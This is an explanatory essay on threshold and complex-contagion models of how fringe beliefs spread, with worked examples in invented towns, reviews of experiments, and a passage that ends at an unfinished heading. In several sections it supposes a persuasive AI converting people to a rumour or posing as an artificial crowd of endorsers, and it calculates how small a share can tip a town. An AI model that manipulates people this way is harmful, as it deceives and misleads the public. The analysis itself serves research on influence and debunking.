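# Could persuasive AI agents change how fringe beliefs spread?

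## What is an adoption threshold, and how do simple and complex contagion differ?

An adoption threshold is the number or share of a person's contacts who must take up a belief or behaviour before that person does. Sociologists use the idea to explain why some things spread quickly through a population while others stay with a few enthusiasts. A person can learn a football result from a single contact, but will usually join a strike only after seeing other people join.

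The same reasoning may apply to fringe beliefs, meaning claims that few people hold and that contradict the accepted account of the evidence. Researchers have studied one kind most, conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret plots of powerful groups. Fringe beliefs reach many people but convince few, possibly because a lone believer seldom persuades anyone. Conversational AI, a large language model that talks with a person in text or speech, might change that, because it can talk with many people separately and answer each person's doubts. It can argue either for or against a fringe belief.

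### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the standard form of the idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He considered choices between two options where the costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. His main example is a riot. The risk of arrest falls as more people join, so a person who would never start a riot might join a large one. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person sees the benefits of joining as greater than the costs. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while a cautious person may wait until 80 or 90 per cent of the crowd has joined.

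Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2. Nobody will join after just one person has rioted, so the riot ends with the person who broke the window. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

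Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a more extreme case. Suppose everybody in the square has a threshold of 1. They are all far more eager than the average member of Granovetter's crowd, but nothing happens because each is waiting for somebody else to start.

Granovetter included rumours among the uses of his model. He noted that some people need to hear a rumour from more than one person before they believe it enough to spread it, and he treated this "credulity" as a threshold. Rumours complicate the model, however, because a person who hears one often has to guess how many people believe it, whereas a rioter can count the other rioters.

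Granovetter assumed the thresholds in his model, whereas Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) measured some in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*. They offered 399 participants a series of "products", each an urn of 40 coloured balls. Participants who adopted a product drew a ball and earned 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange. Those who declined earned a certain 100 points. Participants stated whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had done so. When 90 per cent of the balls were blue and all were visible, the average adopter needed 0.30 peers. Hiding half of the balls raised the figure to 1.59. Showing all the balls but making only half of them blue raised it to 1.83. Under every condition some participants needed one peer or none, so Lazzaro and colleagues regard simple and complex adoption as two regions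 of a single distribution. About 7 per cent of the response patterns had no threshold, because the participant would adopt at one level of peer support and refuse at a higher one.

Betting on an urn is very different from believing in a secret plot, and these participants risked points but not their reputations. Still, the experiment suggests that a person's threshold depends partly on what they are being asked to adopt. If a conversation makes a claim seem more attractive or less uncertain, the listener may need fewer other people to adopt it first.

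### Simple contagion

In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance of causing adoption. Call that chance q. A person resists one exposure with probability 1 − q and resists k of them in a row with probability (1 − q)^k, so

P(adopt after k exposures) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Epidemiologists use the same formula for infection. If q is 0.1, for example, the chance of adoption is 10 per cent after one exposure, 19 per cent after two and 34 per cent after four. Each exposure adds slightly less than the one before because the person may already have adopted. These chances are the same no matter who the exposures come from.

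### Complex contagion

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, used the term complex contagion for anything that a person adopts only after contact with two or more sources. In their basic model the threshold is a step: adoption is impossible below it and certain above it. Real people are less tidy, and later researchers replaced the step with a probability that climbs steeply around the threshold. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, used an S-shaped curve, which in slightly simplified notation is

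P(adopt after hearing from n distinct sources) = L + (H − L) / (1 + e^(−w(n − n₀)))

Here L is the lowest probability and H the highest, n₀ is the number of sources at which the probability is halfway between them, and w sets how steeply the probability rises.

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) uses a simpler model. Each exposure leads to adoption with a base probability p₁ until the person has heard the idea from a set number of different people, and with a higher, reinforced probability p₂ after that. When p₁ and p₂ are equal, the model reduces to simple contagion. The gap between them measures social reinforcement, which is the extra chance of adoption that comes from hearing an idea from several people.

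The table compares the three formulas using made-up parameters. Simple contagion uses q = 0.1. The S-shaped curve uses L = 0, H = 0.6, w = 2 and n₀ = 3. The two-rate model uses p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.3, with the higher rate starting at the third source.

| Distinct sources, one exposure each | Simple contagion | Complex, S-shaped curve | Complex, two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 7% | 4% |
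| 4 | 34% | 53% | 53% |

A lone advocate does much better with the simple contagion, and a group of four does much better with the complex one. "Simple" and "complex" describe the shape of the curve, not how persuasive an idea is. A simple contagion with a q of 0.01 would reach only 4 per cent of people after four exposures. The rarity of a fringe belief is therefore poor evidence that people need several endorsers before they adopt it, since the belief may just be unconvincing at every exposure.

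It also matters whether the threshold is a number of adopters or a share of a person's contacts. Centola and Macy compare a person who needs one adopter among 8 contacts with a person who needs six among 48. The share is the same, but only the second person needs more than one source. If the threshold is a share, contacts who have not adopted count against adoption. Centola and Macy thought that the credibility of an urban legend might depend only on how many people repeat it. A share seems more realistic for a claim that friends openly ridicule.

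### One voice many times, or many voices once

Suppose one enthusiast tells a friend about an idea four times. Under simple contagion, the friend has a 34 per cent chance of adopting it, the same as if four different people had each mentioned it once. On the S-shaped curve, the enthusiast counts only once, so the chance stays at 1 per cent. In the two-rate model, four exposures at the base rate give a chance of about 8 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for four separate people.

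Wan and colleagues explain the difference with a coin. Two tosses are more likely than one to produce at least one head (75 per cent against 50), even though the chance of heads on each toss is the same. Similarly, repetition by one source gives an idea more chances to be adopted, while social reinforcement makes adoption more likely at each exposure.

People distinguish less cleanly than the models do between hearing something repeatedly from one person and hearing it from several. In six experiments, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) found that an opinion seems more widespread when one member of a group keeps repeating it, even to listeners who know that they are hearing the same person. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio (2024) measured belief directly by showing 229 Americans true but unfamiliar news headlines next to photographs of the people who had supposedly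 shared them. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person and others with three different people. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), new headlines averaged 3.66, headlines from one repeated source 3.81 and headlines from three sources 3.79. Poor memory may partly explain this, since participants asked how many people had shared a headline gave an average of 1.92 when the answer was one and 2.11 when it was three.

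A longer series of messages gave a different result. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had 132 people read mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. After one post for and one against, participants read nine more in favour, in three batches. Some saw the same expert cited in every favourable post, while the rest saw a new expert cited each time. Confidence rose in both groups after the first batch, then levelled off in the same-expert group but kept rising in the other. A second experiment with posts against the crops found the same pattern. Neither the headlines nor the claims about crops were fringe beliefs, and the sources were strangers, so these results are only a rough guide to how friends influence each other. They suggest that one source repeated several times can initially be as persuasive as several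 different sources, and that the advantage of having different sources appears later.

### Why one source may not be enough

Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait for several sources. The examples below illustrate each reason with an invented fringe belief that a town's water company is secretly putting a sedative in the water.

Some acts are worthwhile only if others join in, which Centola and Macy call strategic complementarity. A household that believes in the sedative and stops paying its water bill on its own gets cut off, but a thousand households doing so together might force an inquiry. Each therefore has good reason to wait for the rest.

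Another reason is that a surprising story is more credible when it comes from several people, since one person may have made it up. A resident might ignore a neighbour who complains of feeling drowsy after drinking tap water, then take the idea seriously when a pharmacist and a cousin across town mention it too.

Legitimacy concerns what other people will think. A resident who is half convinced may fear looking like a crank and say nothing at a parents' evening until a few respected people have spoken up.

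Finally, Centola and Macy describe shared emotion, which builds up when people gather in one place. A packed public meeting with one angry speaker after another could win over residents who would have been unmoved by a written summary of the same speeches.

An AI can supply some of these four better than others. It can offer arguments and apparent evidence, which affect a belief's credibility, and its agreement may make the belief feel more respectable. But it cannot take an action such as refusing to pay a water bill.

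### Believing, endorsing and sharing

"Adoption" can mean private belief, public endorsement or sharing, and the four reasons don't all apply to the same one. Private belief is thinking the claim is true. Public endorsement is support that others can see, such as signing a petition or defending the claim at a meeting. Sharing is passing the claim on, with or without approval. The resident at the parents' evening has a low threshold for belief and a high one for endorsement.

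People can also support or share a theory without believing it. Ichino and Räikkä argue in *Non-Doxastic Conspiracy Theories* (2021) that some conspiracy theories have many supporters who do not really believe them, and that debunking which assumes belief will fail with these people. Sharing can depend even less on belief. In *Social Motives for Sharing Conspiracy Theories*, an early version of *Beyond belief* (2023), Ren, Dimant and Schweitzer found across three studies with 1,560 online participants that people will give up some accuracy in what they share to build social connections. Participants knew that factual news was more accurate than conspiracy theories, but expected the conspiracy theories to bring them more social value. In the experiment on genetically modified crops, by contrast, the posts raised confidence but only 30.6 per cent of participants were willing to share one.

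An experiment with AI also found a gap between attitudes and behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked either with an AI that tried to win their support for a real petition or with one that discussed a neutral subject. The petitions covered ordinary political issues, such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by more than 10 percentage points. Instructing the AI to rely on information about the issue produced relatively larger effects on attitudes, but not on behaviour. An effect on one is therefore weak evidence of an effect on the other.

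### How researchers express attitude change

This research often reports effects in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 20 per cent of people sign a petition without the AI and 30 per cent sign with it, the effect is 10 percentage points, or a 50 per cent increase on the starting figure. The percentage increase sounds more impressive and depends heavily on how low the start was.

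For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points. In the petition experiment, the estimated effects on attitudes were 0.15 standard deviations for the petition and 0.18 for the organisation behind it. This unit allows comparison between studies that use different scales, but studies can divide by different standard deviations. In Pillai and Fazio's experiment, repetition by one source raised ratings by 0.15 points on the six-point scale. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation between participants, but the published effect is 0.29 because it was calculated using the standard deviation of the changes within each participant.

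Neither unit shows how many people changed their minds, because a shift of a few points makes someone a believer only if they were already close to believing. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which participants rated highly implausible statements, such as the claim that earthquakes cause monsoons, from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Repetition made the statements seem less false on average, but the ratings stayed well below zero. The average also combined shifts in opposite directions, with 53 per cent of participants moving towards belief and 28 per cent moving away from it.

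### The hypothesis

The hypothesis under test is that a tailored conversation with an AI can replace some of the human reinforcement a person would otherwise need before adopting a fringe belief. If so, the conversation would shift the whole S-shaped curve to the left. If it had the same effect as one human source, a person who had heard the claim from two people would be as likely to adopt it as a person who had heard it from three. With the invented numbers above, the chance of adoption would rise from 7 to 30 per cent.

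This is a stronger claim than saying that AI is persuasive. A conversation could raise everyone's belief by the same few points, however many of their friends agreed, without reducing the need for those friends' agreement. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment has to vary both the conversation and the number of human endorsers, and test whether the conversation makes up for having fewer endorsers. Conversely, an AI that argues for the accepted account could move the curve to the right, so that it takes four believers to achieve what three did before.

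## When does a small change in thresholds change the outcome?

A small fall in people's thresholds can have almost no effect in one population but spread a belief to nearly everyone in another. The outcome depends on how thresholds vary across the population and who hears from whom. In Granovetter's riot example, replacing one person cuts the number of rioters from 100 to one. This is a special case because each rioter depends on the one before, but the outcome can change just as suddenly with smoother, more realistic distributions of thresholds.

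### Where adoption comes to rest

Let r be the share of people who have adopted a belief, and F(r) the share of people whose threshold is at or below r. If 10 per cent of a town believes a rumour this week, everyone with a threshold of 10 per cent or less will believe it next week. Granovetter therefore took the next value of r to be F(r). Adoption stops changing when the next value is the same as the present one:

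r = F(r)

At such a resting point, the people who have adopted are exactly those whose thresholds are met. When F(r) is larger than r, more people are ready to adopt than have adopted, so adoption rises. When F(r) is smaller than r, some adopters' thresholds are not met, so adoption falls.

A population can have several resting points, or levels at which adoption can hold steady. Some are stable, so adoption returns to them after a small disturbance. Others are tipping points, where adoption sinks to a lower level from just below and keeps climbing from just above.

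Granovetter modeled this with 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation while keeping the average fixed, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He saw no obvious sociological explanation for the jump. It happens because there is no longer a low number of rioters at which the spread stops, so people keep joining until almost everyone has.

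### Two invented towns

Suppose that the rumour about a sedative in the water reaches two towns, Easton and Weston. Thresholds follow a bell curve in both towns, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points and an average of 25 per cent in Easton and 30 per cent in Weston. The residents whose thresholds fall below zero, 1.9 per cent of Easton and 0.6 per cent of Weston, believe the rumour without any encouragement. Solving r = F(r) shows that adoption then climbs to 4.0 per cent in Easton and 0.7 per cent in Weston, and stops.

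Suppose conversations with an AI lower everyone's threshold by one percentage point. In Weston, adoption rises from 0.7 to 1.0 per cent. In Easton, the low resting point disappears and almost everyone ends up believing the rumour.

The towns respond so differently because Easton was already close to tipping. If 6.4 per cent of its residents believed the rumour, 6.1 per cent would have thresholds low enough to go on believing it. Only that shortfall of about a third of a percentage point stopped the rumour from spreading further, and a one-point fall in thresholds is more than enough to close it. At the equivalent point in Weston, if 11.4 per cent of residents believed the rumour, only 6.1 per cent would go on believing it, a shortfall of more than five points.

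Adoption in Easton would surge with little warning. Seven rounds after thresholds fall, it has risen only from 4 to 10 per cent, but five rounds later it is above 99 per cent.

Lowering someone's threshold by one point would be a small effect for an AI to have. For someone with 100 relevant contacts, it means needing one fewer endorser. How the effect varies between people also matters. Lowering the thresholds of 3 per cent of Easton's residents by 10 points each would tip the town, but lowering every resident's threshold by 0.3 points would not, even though the average fall is the same. An experiment that reports only an average effect could therefore miss the variation between people, which may matter most.

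### Converts and artificial crowds

Lower thresholds still leave most people waiting for others. An AI might also convert some people outright, so that they believe the rumour whatever their neighbours think. If a is the share of such converts, and everyone else keeps their old threshold, adoption comes to rest where

r = a + (1 − a)F(r)

*A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* (Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses an equation of this form for people who are certain to act, and adds a group who never will. Converting about 0.4 per cent of residents at random is enough to tip Easton, while Weston needs about 5.7 per cent. The calculation assumes that the AI is as likely to convert a stubborn resident as a receptive one. If it mostly wins over people who would have believed the rumour anyway, it will need more converts.

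An AI could instead imitate a crowd. Granovetter allowed for people misjudging how many others have joined. In one of his examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a bystander will join once 50 per cent are rioting. The bystander has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. To the bystander, 63 out of 120 people seem to be rioting, or 52.5 per cent, so the bystander joins.

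Artificial endorsers have a similar effect. Suppose they make up a share s of the voices that each person hears, and that people take them for real. Perceived adoption is then s + (1 − s)r, and real adoption comes to rest where

r = F(s + (1 − s)r)

Artificial endorsers tip the towns at the same shares as converts, 0.4 per cent in Easton and 5.7 per cent in Weston. Below those shares, converts have a larger effect. If converts made up 5 per cent of Weston, total adoption would settle at 8.4 per cent. If artificial endorsers made up 5 per cent of the voices, adoption would also appear to be 8.4 per cent, but only 3.6 per cent of residents would believe the rumour.

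| Illustration with invented towns | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | 25% | 30% |
| Adoption without AI | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Adoption after every threshold falls by one point | nearly 100% | 1.0% |
| Lasting converts needed to tip the town | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Artificial share of voices needed to tip the town | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Adoption that a temporary campaign must exceed | 8.6% | 19.8% |

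The last row is for an AI that persuades people for a while and then stops, after which everyone goes back to their old threshold. If the campaign takes Easton to 8 per cent, the rumour falls back to 4 per cent, but if Easton reaches 9 per cent, the rumour keeps spreading without more help.

Before the AI arrives, few people in either town believe the rumour. Telling which town is close to tipping requires knowing the distribution of thresholds, but Wiedermann and colleagues consider individual thresholds difficult, if not impossible, to quantify without prior assumptions. This makes it much harder to forecast the AI's effect on a real society.

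### Debunking

The same equations can describe the opposite case, an AI that argues for the accepted account. Such an AI can raise thresholds, make some people immune to the rumour, or add sceptical voices so that the rumour seems less popular.

Suppose a persuasive AI has lowered Easton's average threshold to 24 per cent, but few people believe the rumour yet. Raising the average by 0.7 points would restore a low resting point. Making a share d of residents immune, so that r = (1 − d)F(r), would also restore one, but d would have to be about 10 per cent, far more than the 0.4 per cent of converts that could tip the original town. Few randomly chosen residents would otherwise believe at this stage, so converting one adds almost one believer on average, while making one immune usually has no immediate effect. A debunker who could find the most receptive residents would need to reach fewer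 people.

Changing believers' minds without changing their thresholds has little lasting effect in this model. If debunking halved the share of believers in the original Easton, from 4 to 2 per cent, it would climb back to 4 per cent.

Delay makes debunking much harder. Once everyone in Easton believes the rumour, they are all surrounded by believers, so the average threshold would have to rise above about 75 per cent for the belief to collapse. Wiedermann and colleagues found the same pattern, called hysteresis, in their own model, where a population that has tipped can stay tipped after the conditions that tipped it have gone. The 75 per cent figure depends on the unrealistic assumptions that everyone in Easton can be persuaded and that people abandon a belief as readily as they adopt it.

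### When people hear only from their contacts

So far we have assumed that all residents know, or think they know, how many people in the whole town believe the rumour. Real people mostly hear from friends, relatives and colleagues. When Granovetter gave friends extra influence in the crowd whose thresholds ran from 0 to 99, the riot no longer reliably reached all 100 people. In most of the versions he simulated, the most common result was a single rioter.

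*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) shows when a belief can spread from one person through a large network. In the model, each person adopts the belief once a certain share of their contacts have, and then keeps it. Links between people are random and fairly sparse, so the first adopter's contacts seldom know one another. This means that hardly anyone has two adopters among their contacts at the start, so the belief can spread only through people who need just one.

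Watts called these people vulnerable. A person with k contacts is vulnerable if their threshold is no higher than 1/k. With a threshold of 18 per cent, someone with five contacts is vulnerable, because one contact is 20 per cent of the total, but someone with six is not, because one contact is 17 per cent.

A belief can start a very large cascade when

Σ k(k − 1) F(1/k) pₖ / z > 1

Here pₖ is the share of people who have k contacts, z is the average number of contacts, and F(1/k) is the chance that a person with k contacts is vulnerable. The sum runs over all values of k. The formula includes k because people with more contacts are easier to reach, and k − 1 because a person reached through one contact has k − 1 others to influence. The left-hand side is therefore the average number of new links the belief can spread along after it travels along one link. It works like the reproduction number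 of a disease, which is the average number of further cases that each case produces.

When the figure is above 1, the vulnerable people form a connected group that runs through the network. Once that group has adopted the belief, the rest start to hear it from several adopters at once, and even those who were not vulnerable may adopt it. Watts concluded that an innovation's success may depend less on its first advocates than on whether the receptive people around them are connected to each other.

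In a random network where people have an average of 6.5 contacts and all have the same threshold, lowering that threshold from 19 to 17 per cent doesn't change who is vulnerable, so the left-hand side stays at 0.73. Lowering it to 16 per cent makes everyone with six contacts vulnerable too, which raises the left-hand side to 1.45 and makes large cascades possible. Thresholds vary in a real population, so the change would be less abrupt. Watts found that greater variation in thresholds makes large cascades possible under a wider range of conditions.

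Large cascades can be rare even when they are possible. Watts simulated a network of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 contacts, close to the point where large cascades become impossible. In 1,000 attempts, almost every cascade died out quickly, but one spread through the whole network. Nothing about its starting point had distinguished it from the others beforehand. A long run of fringe beliefs that failed to spread is therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail too.

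### Reach against reinforcement

In Watts's random networks, a person's contacts rarely know each other, but most people's friends do. Researchers call networks with many such connections between friends clustered. A long tie links two people who have no contacts in common. It can carry news to a distant group, but it gives the person at the far end only one source. Centola and Macy argued that complex contagions therefore spread better through clusters, where several friends can reinforce one another, than through long ties.

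Wan and colleagues tested how general this is with their two-rate model, in which p₁ is the chance of adoption per exposure before reinforcement and p₂ is the chance after it. They ran the model on clustered networks, where people stand in a ring and know only their nearest neighbours, and on random networks with the same number of links. They covered the whole range of p₁ and p₂ where p₂ was at least as large as p₁, and ran each combination 100 times on each type of network.

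There is a trade-off between reaching new people and reinforcing the message. Suppose that three linked people believe a rumour and that everyone has six contacts. In a random network, the three can reach 14 others, each of whom hears the rumour from only one believer. In a ring where everyone is linked to the three nearest people on either side, three adjacent believers reach only six others, but two of those hear it from all three believers and two more hear it from two.

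Which network produces more new believers in the first round depends on p₁. With the invented rates from the earlier table (p₁ = 2 per cent, and p₂ = 30 per cent from the third source onward), the ring produces an average of 0.77 and the random network 0.28. If p₁ is 15 per cent, the random network produces 2.1 and the ring 1.8, because reaching more people then helps more than reinforcement does.

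On a random network, Wan and colleagues found, a belief either spreads readily or hardly spreads at all, depending on whether p₁ exceeds

p₁* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

Here k is the number of contacts and T is the number of rounds for which a new adopter keeps influencing others. At p₁*, each adopter wins over one more person on average. With 10 contacts, p₁* is 11 per cent if adopters are influential for one round, but only 2.3 per cent if they are influential for five. Beliefs that people keep talking about can therefore spread even when each conversation is much less persuasive.

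The belief spread further on clustered networks in only a small part of the range. The most favourable setting tested had 10 contacts, one round of influence, and reinforcement that started at the second source. Even there, clustering increased the final number of adopters by at least 5 per cent of the population in just 22 per cent of the combinations of p₁ and p₂. In most other cases, the belief spread equally far on both networks or further on the random one. Where it spread fully on both, it spread faster on the random network.

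The 22 per cent is a share of mathematical possibilities, and real beliefs may not be spread evenly across them. Clusters help most when p₁ is close to zero and p₂ is high, as with a belief that sounds absurd from one person but plausible from several. Wan and colleagues reply that clustering gave a 5 per cent advantage only when p₂ was nearly twice p₁ or more, and that studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. But those studies cover peer influence in general, and fringe beliefs could be an exception.

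### How long ties can help complex contagions

The disagreement with Centola and Macy is largely about how strictly people apply their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) showed that a little adoption below the threshold can reverse the advantage of clustered networks.

The first case is a ring of people who each know the two nearest people on either side. Each person adopts the belief once two of their contacts hold it, and it starts with two people who are next to each other. In each round, the person next to each end of the believing group has two believing contacts and joins. The group grows by two people a round, so it takes about 500 rounds to cover a ring of 1,000.

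Eckles and colleagues then kept each person's links to the people immediately beside them, but replaced the other links with long ties to random people. If everyone strictly needs two sources, the belief can get stuck, because the next person along the ring now has only one believing neighbour. But if a person with one believing contact has a small chance, q, of adopting the belief in each round, the group of believers can spread slowly along the ring. As the group grows, so does its number of long ties, and eventually two of these lead to the same distant person. That person then has the two sources they need and can start a new group far from the first.

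In a ring of n people, the first group needs to grow to only about the square root of n for the coincidence to occur, or about 1,000 people in a population of a million. It happens this early for the same reason that two people in a fairly small class often share a birthday.

Eckles and colleagues proved that, in large networks, the version with long ties spreads the belief faster as long as q is well above 1/√n, which is 0.1 per cent for a million people. Higher thresholds require more of this accidental adoption, and the comparable figure is about 1 per cent if people need three sources. In their simulations of smaller networks, replacing only a few links sometimes slowed the spread, because it broke up local support without creating enough long ties to start new groups.

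The pattern found on an artificial ring also appears on maps of real social networks. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Eckles and colleagues simulated a belief spreading through villages in China, India and Uganda and through Facebook friendships at American colleges. A person with two adopting contacts was certain to adopt the belief, and a person with one had a 5 per cent chance. Replacing a tenth of the links with random ones reduced the average time the belief took to reach 90 per cent of the network. The time also fell when the chance of adopting from one contact was 0.1 per cent. Because the adoption was simulated, this is evidence about the shape of social networks, not about how people form beliefs.

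How readily people adopt from one source therefore matters a great deal. Eckles and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people had a substantial chance of adopting when only one contact had adopted, and each additional adopter multiplied the rate by less than five. A strict threshold does not fit those results.

If these models are right, conversational AI could help some fringe beliefs spread beyond the clusters where they began. This is an inference, because neither Wan nor Eckles and their colleagues modelled an AI. A belief held by a close group of friends may rarely spread further because outsiders hear it from only one person and dismiss it. If those outsiders then ask an AI about the claim and the AI makes it sound plausible, p₁ rises. With 10 contacts and five rounds of influence, raising p₁ from 2 to 2.5 per cent would increase the average number of people each adopter wins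 over on a random network from 0.86 to 1.07, enough for the belief to keep spreading without the cluster.

An AI that makes outsiders slightly more sceptical could instead confine the belief to its cluster. Either way, the AI has to influence people outside the original group. If it talks mainly to existing believers and their close friends, it will strengthen reinforcement inside the cluster but do little to spread the belief further. If it converts distant strangers directly, new groups of believers can form without the belief spreading through existing ties.

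### Forgetting, opposition and changing ties

In the models of Watts and of Wan and colleagues, people who adopt a belief never give it up. This assumption could matter a great deal for the inference about AI, because a belief that fades within weeks of a conversation with an AI might not last until the person encounters a second source. Eckles and colleagues found that long ties lose their advantage if people reconsider from scratch in every round, because those who adopted from one source soon drop out and the believing group cannot grow. Their proof of that advantage only covers cases where the probability of dropping out in each round is well below 1/√n, which is 0.1 per cent for a population of a million.

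Opposition also makes tipping harder. Wiedermann and colleagues criticised the original threshold model because, with bell-shaped thresholds, it usually ends with either almost nobody or everybody acting. Real populations contain people who will never join. Suppose a fifth of Easton would reject the rumour whatever anybody else believed. Lowering the other residents' thresholds by one point would raise adoption only from 2.4 to 3.5 per cent, and the town would not tip. To tip it, 1.9 per cent of residents would have to be converted instead of 0.4 per cent, and the rumour would stop at 80 per cent.

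Wiedermann and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulated networks of 100,000 people with an average of 10 contacts. When everyone was open to acting and needed more than half of their contacts to act first, a large enough committed minority could set off a cascade. When only 56 per cent were open to acting, no committed minority could, whatever its size. The people who were not open to acting only refused to join, though. They did not argue back, mock believers or persuade others to leave.

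The networks in all these models stay fixed while the belief spreads. A new believer may lose sceptical friends and find sympathetic ones online, which would replace long ties with a cluster. Wan and colleagues also leave out differences in tie strength and the tendency of similar people to befriend each other. If people trust their distant contacts less than their close friends, long ties will spread a belief less effectively than in the simulations.

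The models also treat adoption as visible to other people. Someone who comes to believe a claim after talking to an AI but tells nobody does not move anyone else closer to their threshold.

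## Do fringe beliefs need support from several people to spread?

Ideas often spread more easily when several people endorse them, but there is little evidence that people need several endorsers before they adopt a fringe belief. The best experiments on social reinforcement used harmless behaviours, such as joining a website. A large recent study tracked conspiracy theories, but it only observed what people posted, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

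### Joining a health forum

People choose friends who resemble them, so friends may share a belief without having influenced each other. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) avoided this problem by choosing people's contacts for them. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them a set of anonymous "health buddies" they could not talk to. When a buddy registered for a new online health forum, the participant received an email inviting them to register too. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so participants could not hear of it any other way.

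Centola randomly assigned participants to either a clustered network, in which a person's buddies were also linked to one another, or a random one. Everyone had six buddies, or eight in the largest networks. He ran six matched pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network, and started each network with a single "seed" who invited their buddies. After three weeks, an average of 54 per cent of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones. Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

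A simple contagion would normally spread at least as well on the random network, so the result is good evidence of social reinforcement. Participants were also more likely to register after a second email than after only one. A third email increased the likelihood by less, and further emails had no significant effect, though few participants received that many.

However, some people registered after hearing from only one source. The seed's buddies had at first heard only from the seed, so if everyone had needed two sources, nobody would have registered. The two-rate model, with p₁ well above zero, fits better than a strict threshold.

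Reinforcement may also affect commitment. Fewer than 15 per cent of people who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30 per cent of those who registered after two and 40 per cent of those who registered after three. But Centola did not assign the number of emails at random. Anyone who registered after the first email received no more, and people who sign up that quickly may also lose interest quickly.

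Registering for a forum is free and does not invite ridicule. Centola expected more demanding behaviours, such as dieting or getting vaccinated, to need more reinforcement. By the same reasoning, a belief that invites ridicule should also need more, but his experiment did not test this.

### A minority with a different name

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a committed minority can overturn an established convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members of a group at random, showed both partners the same photograph of a face and asked them to name it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. After each group had settled on one name, which happened quickly, the researchers added confederates who kept using a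 different one.

In five groups, confederates made up 21 per cent or less of the players, and by the end an average of 6 per cent of the other players had adopted the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and at least 72 per cent of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome, much as one person did in Granovetter's crowd.

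The 25 per cent tipping point depends on the game. In the researchers' model, each player chooses the name that would have earned the most with the partners they remember, and the tipping point rises as players remember more partners. Centola and colleagues stress that they do not expect the same figure elsewhere.

In this game, a name was worth using only if other players used it, and nobody had to believe anything. The closest parallel for a fringe belief is what people will say in public, since agreeing with the people around them often brings social rewards. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what convinces someone in private.

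### Hashtags and bots

Mønsted and colleagues, whose S-shaped curve appeared earlier, tested this on Twitter (now X) users. They ran 39 automated accounts, or bots, with about 25,000 followers in total. Whenever someone followed one bot, the researchers tried to get that person to follow the others too, so many people followed several. They then used the bots to promote eight hashtags new to Twitter and recorded which followers retweeted them.

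Most of the hashtags were benign, such as those encouraging people to get a flu vaccination, high-five a stranger or share pictures of a turkey with a celebrity's face. The closest to a dubious claim was a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The researchers measured whether people shared the hashtags, but not whether they believed what they were sharing.

The researchers could not tell which tweets a follower had seen, so they assumed that followers saw each tweet with the same probability and repeated the analysis for a wide range of probabilities. Their simple model counted every tweet a follower saw, whichever bot it came from. Their complex model counted only the number of different bots whose tweets the follower saw, and used the S-shaped curve. The complex model fitted better at every probability, though only slightly better when they assumed that followers saw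 less than a tenth of the tweets.

The models in this comparison differ in both what counts as an exposure and the shape of the curve. The simple model's errors suggest that the first difference mattered more. When the researchers assumed that followers saw a fifth of the tweets, the simple model predicted too few retweets after a small number of exposures and too many after a large number. If people had needed a threshold number of exposures before retweeting, the errors should have gone the other way. A likely explanation is that hearing from the same bot again added little. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a threshold than for the idea that different sources matter more than repetition.

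The number of bots a person followed was also not random, because it depended partly on how readily that person follows strangers, and people who readily follow strangers may also retweet more.

### Conspiracy theories during the pandemic

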